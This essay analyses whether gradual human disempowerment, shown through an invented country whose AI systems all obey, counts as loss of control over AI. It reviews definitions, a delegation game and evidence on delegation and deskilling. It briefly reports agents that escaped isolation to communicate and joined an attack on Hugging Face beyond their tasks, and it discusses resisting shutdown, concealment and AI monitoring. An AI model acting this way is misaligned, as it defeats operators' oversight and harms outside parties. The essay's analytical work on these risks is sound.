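# Does Gradual Human Disempowerment Count as Loss of Control over AI When No AI Is Misaligned?

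## The question and an example

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a category of risk that governments, AI companies and researchers try to assess. Under every definition, humans lose the ability to direct something important, but the definitions differ on what that is and how the loss happens. Most of the literature concerns AI systems that act against the people who run them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another route, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because machines become more competitive than humans in almost every role. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Researchers disagree about whether to call it loss of control.

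An invented country, Marland, illustrates the disagreement. Every AI system in Marland follows its instructions. A freight company lets an AI system set its prices because a competitor has done so and is taking its customers. Later the company also lets the system choose suppliers, and then decide which depots to close. The finance ministry lets an AI system handle its borrowing because other governments already borrow this way, and a ministry that waits for its officials pays more interest. Newspapers and broadcasters let AI systems pick and write stories after the first outlet to try it doubles its audience. Each handover makes sense at the time, and someone with the authority to do so approves it.

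Twenty years on, Marlanders still vote, own shares and sign orders. The freight company's shareholders once voted to bring back human managers. The system handed over control the same afternoon, but the company lost a third of its contracts by spring, and the shareholders reversed their vote. When a minister cancels the borrowing system, her order is carried out exactly, but the government then faces an interest bill that the budget cannot cover, and she restores the system. Elections change the government but barely change the budget, because every party depends on the same automated firms for revenue.

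No general or billionaire runs Marland. Owners and ministers have lost influence along with everyone else, whereas in human power concentration, a small group keeps or gains influence while most people lose it. Marland is a purely structural case, in which all humans lose influence through incentives and interactions among many actors, even though every AI system does what its deployers want.

Is this loss of control over AI?

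Those who answer yes argue that people want control so that they can decide what happens to them, which Marlanders cannot do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that humans can lose this without any AI gaining it. They point out that a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Similarly, obedient machines are of little use to a country that cannot get what it wants out of them. Kulveit and colleagues write of "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists a scenario of gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control".

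Those who answer no hold that control over AI is a relation between people and machines, and that in Marland this relation is intact. Any operator can stop or redirect any system, and the system complies. Operators cannot make their competitors stop too, but those who answer no see this as a failure of politics and markets. If "loss of control" covers Marland, they argue, it could also cover every bad result of competition in which AI plays a part, and an engineer who tests whether a system obeys a shutdown command would learn nothing about many of the cases it covers. They can still consider Marland a catastrophe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, uses the term in a way that fits this answer. It reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control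 is extremely costly or impossible.

Both sides can accept the whole story of Marland. They disagree about whether loss of control has to mean losing control of the AI systems or can mean losing control of outcomes. Chin and colleagues complain that writers blur the two and assume that people lose control of outcomes by losing control of the systems. Both answers have problems. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, so one may wonder how much of it is about AI. And "outside of anyone's control" is less clear than it looks when each system has an operator but nobody can steer all of them together.

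Unlike Marland's freight system, which would not have acted outside its task, real AI agents have acted outside theirs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack, with agents going ahead even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

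### The basic terms

Marland's systems are general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A program that only looks for tumours in scans is not general-purpose. A general-purpose model that sets freight prices can, with some adaptation, also manage debt or write the evening news. Many such systems now work as agents. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools at its disposal.

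Alignment is harder to define, because a system is always aligned to someone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. A chatbot that refuses a request because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned to the developer, even though it doesn't do what the user wants. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by counting conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole as misalignment, depending on the context.

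Every system in Marland is aligned to the organisation that deploys it, but it is much less obvious that the systems are aligned to Marland's society. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to economies, cultures and states, which they consider aligned when they broadly produce what people want. In this vocabulary, Marland has a misaligned economy even though its machines are aligned, and the two descriptions are consistent.

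Alignment also differs from control. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment to the developer as sufficient but not necessary for the developer's control, since safety measures might restrain a misaligned system. Researchers disagree about whether any measures could restrain a very capable one.

In this literature, power-seeking means gathering resources, preserving oneself and resisting interference. The idea is that an agent which pursues almost any goal with enough persistence will tend to do these things because they help it reach the goal, even if nobody built in a wish for power. For example, a system with the goal of keeping freight moving cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently goal-directed version would have a reason to prevent that. Marland has no power-seeking AI, because its systems acquire money and customers on their owners' instructions and give them up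 when told to.

Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else. People do it constantly and can usually take the decision back. Competitive delegation is delegation to AI because rivals who delegate would otherwise win, and this makes the decision hard to take back. Habit can make it even harder. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

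In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, either because their own goals are misaligned or because someone directed them to. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising effective oversight because they have delegated too much, and no AI system resists them. Marland is close to the passive kind but doesn't match it exactly. The minister may understand what the borrowing system does and be able to overrule it on any given day, but she still has no better option.

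### Why a scientific assessment has to decide

People can discuss Marland without settling what "loss of control" means, but scientists who write an assessment put one likelihood or verdict under that name, and officials act on it. For example, the European Union has a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI. It names four systemic risks for them to assess, and one of the four is loss of control, so somebody has to settle what the term covers.

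To judge the evidence for that risk, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties of AI systems, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself). They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits, and they gave no probability. They also state that they left out passive and delegated routes, which is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable. An official who remembers only the term "loss of control" and the verdict will not know about this exclusion. Because of it, the verdict would be the same whether the Marland scenario were nearly certain or impossible.

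Percentages raise the same difficulty. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question came from a survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%. The median among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' figure is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk notes, it probably echoes what humans have written.

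Each model had to pick one main cause out of four. At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers went to loss of control, labelled "rogue AI". Another 10% went to "AI race", which includes competition that compels people to "cede control to AIs". If permanent, Marland's condition would fall within the disempowerment that the question asks about, but it fits most naturally under "AI race", outside loss of control. Merging the two categories would raise loss of control's share to 98% without changing any answers.

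The same choice arises in official reviews. In its passage on consequences, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses how "active or passive loss of control" could lead to catastrophe. In the next edition, a year later, Bengio and colleagues set the passive kind aside in a footnote. Readers who compare the two editions to see whether experts have grown more worried need to know about this change. The United Nations panel has so far used the term to mean losing control of one or more AI agents, and its main concern is systems that hide their capabilities or intentions. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's 40 experts to deliver their first comprehensive report in 2027. They will also have to decide whether to include a country like Marland and, if so, under which heading.

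### Three kinds of disagreement

People who argue about Marland may disagree about what will happen, what the words mean, or what is worth protecting. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) divides guests' arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast more finely, into statements of current fact, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The first three all bear on what will happen.

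Much of the Marland example is open to doubt on that point. A real finance ministry might keep its officials and accept the extra interest. Voters might notice in the fifth year and back a law that binds every firm at once, so that no firm loses by complying. Data can in principle settle these questions, though perhaps late. Much of the wider debate is about such questions too. Koçak and colleagues found that guests who disagreed about existential risk from AI differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. Bengio and colleagues say people disagree about how likely loss of control is because they have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

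People can agree completely about events and still disagree about what to call them, as happens with the related term "existential risk". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that finds the debate "often blemished by terminological ambiguity", proposes understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues also count a permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. Marlanders are alive, so Marland's future fits the term as Kulveit and colleagues use it, but not the narrower definition. More data about Marland would not resolve this difference. Each group has to state its definition so that readers can translate between the two.

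People can also disagree about what Marlanders stand to lose. Suppose that Marlanders live long and comfortable lives. One observer will say they have lost nothing important, and another that people who cannot govern themselves have lost something comfort cannot replace. Koçak and colleagues describe a dispute of this form between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman did not contest Kuyda's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but he doubted that relief from an artificial partner counts as the good in question. Better measurements of loneliness cannot settle that dispute, just as better measurements of income would not settle the disagreement about self-government in Marland.

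Definitions and values are also the parts of an argument that people most often leave out. In the podcast interviews, speakers left about 40% of the definitions and 43% of the value judgements unstated, compared with 9% of the factual claims and 5% of the forecasts. The gap is wide, but the exact shares deserve some caution because Koçak and colleagues used language models to reconstruct the missing premises.

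In practice the three kinds of disagreement overlap. The term "loss of control" already appears in European rules and in reports to governments. People who value self-government therefore have a motive to apply it to Marland, while people who fear that tests of AI behaviour will lose their focus have a motive not to. Either group may believe the argument is about a definition. It helps to ask what they would do about Marland if it were called something else.

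## How people could lose influence without a hostile AI

Marland's decline follows an argument that Kulveit and colleagues make about real societies. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these institutions have never been able to run without people. Advanced AI could remove that dependence, and with it a source of human influence that few people notice.

### The argument step by step

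Kulveit and colleagues first claim that large institutions serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. A shoe company makes shoes that fit because people buy them. A government runs schools partly because voters want them and partly because it needs taxpayers who can read. If those reasons disappeared, the schools might stay open for a while out of habit, but probably not permanently.

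People keep institutions in check explicitly by voting, suing, boycotting or shopping elsewhere. They also do so implicitly, even when they aren't trying to, because institutions need people to function. An army needs soldiers who will fire when told to, and a ministry needs clerks who will process its orders, so a ruler planning an atrocity has to find many people willing to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

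If AI did the work of employees, soldiers, officials and artists better and more cheaply, people would no longer be needed in those roles. They would lose the implicit influence that comes from being needed, and their explicit influence would weaken too. A strike achieves nothing if the employer does not need the strikers. Consumers without wages have little to spend, and voters have less power over a government that collects its revenue from automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil or other natural resources, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people built earlier can outlast at least a partial loss of dependence. The loss in Norway is only partial because the country still needs its people to work as teachers,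 nurses and police officers.

Institutions also reward some behaviour that is bad for people. For example, a company can profit from an addictive product, and a politician can gain from a misleading campaign. Human staff pursue such rewards imperfectly, because some of them refuse, leak documents or lose interest. AI systems that do what their employers want would pursue the same rewards more thoroughly. Some critics reply that such a system is not really aligned, but that depends on whose intentions it must follow to count as aligned.

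People could in principle refuse to hand work over to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because firms that insist on close human oversight will make slower and worse decisions than firms that give AI more authority. They also describe pressures that would operate even with mild competition. A company can copy an AI system almost immediately, whereas training an accountant takes years. Laws lag behind the technology. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate.

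When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, their influence over the other two weakens as well. Automated firms pay for lobbying and supply most of the tax revenue, so governments write laws that suit them. Media that AI systems produce and select affect what voters think of those laws. People normally use one institution to repair another, as when voters break up a monopoly or journalists expose a corrupt ministry, but this works less well when they are losing influence over all three at once. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If a country taxed its automated firms and paid every citizen an income, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

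The last step is the conclusion that humanity as a whole could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, permanently.

Much of this rests on a forecast that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stalled, the people in the remaining human roles would keep some, possibly considerable, leverage, just as a few hundred crane operators can close a port. The forecast is easier to believe in 2026 than it was when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but replacing people in most tasks would not necessarily make them dispensable.

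### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans' share of influence over a system shrinks, although their lives may stay the same or even improve. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need from the system, and eventually they may be unable to secure even food and safety. Both can occur in the economy, culture and the state.

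| Domain | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a small part of spending and investment | People cannot earn or buy enough to meet basic needs |
| Culture | People still make and enjoy culture, but AI produces and selects most of it | Culture stops serving human interests and may harm people |
| State | Public services work well, but citizens barely affect decisions | The state neglects or harms citizens, who cannot resist it |

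People can become richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. A generation later it produces 4,000 units, and people decide how to use 200. They have more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%. This loss is only relative, but it could become absolute if people and AI-run firms both need something scarce, such as land or energy, because whoever directs the other 3,800 units can outbid people for it.

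*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models the absolute form. In its flowchart, more capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of viable jobs, and without jobs they cannot afford to survive. The paper classifies this pathway as unintentional and involving many agents. The pathway is simpler than Kulveit and colleagues' argument because the harm comes only through lost jobs. A government could block it by paying everyone an income, but an income would not enable Marland's minister, who is already well fed, to cancel the borrowing system.

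It is debatable whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself. Most individuals already have almost no influence over their country's economy, and a small share of a vast economy might buy a better life than anyone has today. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence collectively. If people cannot change the course of their society, they stay comfortable only as long as it happens to provide for them.

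### A delegation game

A simple game shows how owners can hand over decisions that they would all rather keep. North and South, two freight companies in Marland, each choose between keeping human managers and delegating to an AI system. If both keep their managers, each earns 10 million a year. If only one delegates, it takes customers from the other and earns 14 million, while the other earns 4 million. If both delegate, neither has an advantage. Their savings go to customers through lower prices, and each earns 10 million again.

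Delegating also costs the owners their say over the company. Suppose they would pay 3 million a year to keep it. Subtracting 3 million from any company that delegates gives these results, in millions, with North's first:

| | South keeps managers | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps managers** | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| **North delegates** | 11, 4 | 7, 7 |

If South keeps its managers, North gets 11 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If South delegates, North gets 7 by delegating and 4 by holding back. North therefore does better by delegating whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Both delegate and get 7, although both would prefer the 10 they had before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

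The result depends on how much the owners value their say and how much of the savings they keep. If they valued their say at 5 million, a company that delegated alone would get 9 million, less than the 10 million it gets when both hold back. If its rival had already delegated, it would get 5 million by following and 4 million by refusing. Each company would then do best by copying the other, and owners who trusted each other could both keep their managers. If instead the owners valued their say at 3 million but each kept 4 million of savings when both delegated, each would end up with 11 million. They would be glad to have delegated and would face no dilemma. Employees and the public, who are not players in this game, might still lose influence. That case may be harder to prevent, since nobody with the power to stop it would want to.

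A law could change these incentives by fining companies that delegate. With a fine of 2 million, a company that delegates alone gets 9 million and would do better to hold back. But if both have already delegated, each gets 5 million, and a company that went back to human management alone would get only 4 million. A fine of that size can therefore preserve human management but can't restore it once both companies have delegated. Any fine above 3 million makes holding back the better choice in every case. The fine has to apply to every competitor, because a foreign carrier that Marland cannot fine would take customers from both North and South. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, so they consider international coordination necessary.

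Repeated play can also help. Suppose North and South meet every year, and each keeps its managers until the other delegates, after which both delegate for good. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 million in the first year and loses 3 million in every later year. Breaking it is not profitable if the company values each year's earnings at a quarter or more of the previous year's, and most companies value them at more than that. However, the arrangement works only if each company can see what the other is doing and the first year's advantage is not large enough to bankrupt the rival. Competition authorities may also object when rivals agree to hold back a technology.

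Such an arrangement is also harder to maintain when more companies are involved. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping to it, two companies will both do so about 90% of the time, but twenty will all do so only about 36% of the time. A handful of AI developers might therefore be able to maintain an arrangement that would fail among thousands of freight companies.

Marland's finance ministry is in a harder position than the country's freight companies because it competes with other governments, and no higher authority can fine them. States have sometimes restrained themselves by treaty, but this is easier when they can check compliance, and one government cannot easily see how much another relies on machines to make borrowing decisions.

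### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that AI could cause a disaster without a faulty machine or a malicious user is older than *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse. They added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. One of their examples was the railway before the First World War. Some historians think that mobilisation by rail made the war harder to stop, although the trains ran properly and armies used them as intended.

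In the same year, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Its first part describes a society that becomes very good at achieving whatever it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors grow richer on paper without gaining real control over resources. Institutions come to rely on such measures, and human reasoning gradually loses the ability to compete with systems that improve by trial and error. Unlike in a purely structural case, a reader could call the AI systems in Christiano's account misaligned, because they pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.

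Andrew Critch shifted the emphasis from the machines to the process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process continues even if you replace the individuals who carry it out. If one freight company refuses to automate, for example, another takes its customers, and automation proceeds much as before. In Critch's main story, automated companies in a "production web" trade increasingly with one another and eventually use up resources that humans need to live. Kulveit and colleagues quote both Christiano's account and a later version of Critch's story, which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They mainly add an explanation of why institutions served people in the first place, which lets them extend the argument from companies to states and culture.

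### Evidence of delegation

If the argument is right, people should already be handing more decisions, and more important ones, to AI. Much of the data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because researchers outside AI companies mostly cannot see how people use these systems.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. So, unlike Marland's minister, the people who delegated most per instruction were those best able to judge the results.

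A newer study suggests that people also delegate important tasks to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three independent research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. But people can delegate an important task and still make the final decision, and Claude users are not a representative sample of the population.

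Delegation has gone furthest inside the AI industry. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing code is only part of research, so in September the company published a wider estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and humans only supervise.

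IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, gives the method and results. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

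The rise is so large that it is hard to dismiss as measurement error, but the exact figure is less certain because Claude was rating its own role. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

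The figures don't show whether Anthropic's researchers delegate because of competition or simply because Claude is useful. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI development, as its chief executive has urged. A company in North's position might well say the same, but so might a company that delegated mainly because AI was useful, if coordination merely slowed everything down.

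### Evidence about individual judgement

People who delegate to AI may also become worse at judging its output. The best-known evidence is the study of tumour detection that Bengio and colleagues cite. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

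A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

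| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting results, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The Polish and Norwegian results can be reconciled. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A fall in the odds of 11% to 24% fits both intervals, so the Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. The studies also counted different things. And the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without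 it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

People can keep a skill but stop using it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. This matters for delegation because companies that keep a human in charge often make it quicker for that person to approve than to object.

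Other findings in the same review are weaker. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. That could mean that the tools weaken critical thinking, or that people who think less critically use them more. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested, which is a concern more about who forms people's opinions than about their skills.

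The largest study of that worry is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely see any of this in a chat, so they mostly measured the potential for it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

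Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. A typical example is a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

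More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the AI changed or the people sending feedback did. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users in the short run could make the problem worse.

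Heavy delegation to AI did not always come with high potential for disempowerment. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. People delegate a great deal in programming, with little sign that AI distorts their beliefs or values. Sharma and colleagues caution that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower people, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

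### Evidence about society as a whole

None of these studies shows that people have lost influence over the economy, the state or culture. Marland's minister would easily pass the test in *Who's in Charge?* because she judges her situation correctly, but she still cannot overcome the interest bill. Sharma and colleagues recognise this limit and describe Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what their own study measured.

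Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams outperform people working alone, but their output reflects the team members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing it. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on a whole industry. Bengio and colleagues think many small losses of individual autonomy could add up and cross a threshold for society, but they call such effects "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect them.

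The nearest thing to evidence above the level of the individual concerns oversight within one company. According to IT之家, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see about 50 of the most urgent, or roughly one in 2,000. The company has delegated oversight on a large scale, which may be the only practical way to watch so many agents. It has not yet lost influence, because it could hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

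The important question for Marland is whether it could take decisions back from AI without serious harm to itself, which counts of delegated tasks cannot show. Two companies can each hand 26% of their research to AI, yet only one may be able to take it back next month without losing its business. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, which would show how far people have been displaced. To learn whether people could resume their former roles, researchers would also have to study organisations that tried to take decisions back from AI, and record what they lost by trying and how long the change lasted.

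## Where scientific reports and research papers draw the line

Marland can take decisions back from its AI systems, but it cannot sustain this for long. Governments and researchers have published many definitions of loss of control since 2023, but they were mostly thinking of machines that resist people, so few of the definitions make clear whether a country in Marland's position has lost control.

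### Handing over decisions

In 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It named two factors that could contribute to loss of control. One is that people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems and find it increasingly hard to take them back. The other is that AI systems actively seek influence and reduce human control. The two can combine, since a system that already runs a country's borrowing needs to gain less additional power to escape human control than one that starts with none.

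The account of the first factor comes close to describing Marland. Organisations give AI more control because it works as well as people do, or costs less. As production comes to depend on AI, keeping or restoring human control becomes more expensive. Society may then move against its own long-term interests, although no developer intends this. People may be unable to stop it even if many notice. The government compared the problem to climate change.

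However, the heading above this account refers to handing control to "misaligned AI systems", whereas Marland's systems do what their deployers want. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is a medical algorithm that misdiagnoses patients, which is an error nobody wanted. Another is a recommendation algorithm that leads people to extremist content, which may be doing what the platform built it to do, keeping people watching. The glossary describes alignment as agreement with human values and intentions, without specifying whose.

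Marland fits the text. It also fits the heading if harm to society is enough to make a system misaligned, but not if a system has to depart from its deployer's wishes to count as misaligned. The text is probably the better guide, because it describes control becoming harder to take back, which can happen just as fast when the systems are obedient.

### Active and passive loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, similarly distinguished between active and passive loss of control. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, people lose control passively when they delegate important decisions to AI systems, because they face competition or trust the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee effectively. The report concentrated on the active kind, which most researchers were studying.

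Passive loss of control occurs when delegation brings effective oversight to an end. Marland has clearly delegated, but whether it has lost effective oversight depends on details. If the borrowing system makes 40,000 trades an hour, the minister cannot follow them, and she has lost control passively in the sense the first edition described. But if the system makes one decision a week and explains it in two clear pages, she might read every one, see that some will hurt the country's schools, and approve them because the alternative costs more. She would then be overseeing the system well, yet have no more influence over the budget than in the first case. Read strictly, the passive kind concerns whether people watch and understand the system. Marland's problem is that it has no affordable alternative, and better explanations would not give it one.

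Researchers also divide loss of control by speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) distinguishes decisive loss, a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until something triggers the final loss. It places gradual disempowerment in the slower category. Marland belongs there too, except that nothing triggers its final loss. Nobody could name the day on which Marlanders lost control, so it is hard to say when a definition should start to apply.

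### The second international report

The main definition in the first edition describes loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this wording does not make clear whether it covers cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. Bengio and colleagues settled this in the second edition, published in February 2026, by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

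This change brings the definition closer to the Marland case. The freight company's shareholders had a clear path back to human management, and they failed only because of the lost contracts. Under the old wording, one could say that Marland had a path and chose not to take it. The cost itself can now qualify, provided that the systems were outside anyone's control in the first place.

This definition does not mention what AI systems want or how they tend to behave, so on its own it could reasonably cover Marland. But Bengio and colleagues also name three factors that would have to be present for such a scenario to occur, and one of them rules Marland out.

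The first is an AI system's capability to undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or carrying out long plans. It is unclear whether Marland's systems could do this, since they have never had occasion to try. The third is a deployment environment that gives AI systems the opportunity to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues assess this by how critical the surroundings are, what resources the system can access and what it is permitted to do. Marland's borrowing system would score high on all three, because it works at the centre of public finance, has access to the markets and is permitted to commit the state's money.

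The second factor is a harmful propensity, a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control, whether on someone's instructions or through misalignment. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown. Nobody has told Marland's systems to use their capabilities this way, and they do none of these things. One could still call them misaligned with Marland's society, because Bengio and colleagues allow misalignment to be relative to society as a whole. But that would be a very broad reading of the condition, since Bengio and colleagues say the scenarios they discuss would require systems to use their capabilities in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight.

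The definition is broader than the conditions that follow it because a footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues still call the cases they set aside "passive loss of control", so they leave these cases out of their assessment without denying that they could count as loss of control. They don't give a reason for this choice, but it is unlikely to be unfamiliarity with the argument, because Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to the report's writing group.

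The order of the chapters supports the same conclusion as the conditions. Loss of control appears among risks from malfunctions, next to unreliable systems, but nothing malfunctions in Marland. The footnote refers readers to a section on human autonomy, which is among the systemic risks, for a partial discussion of similar scenarios.

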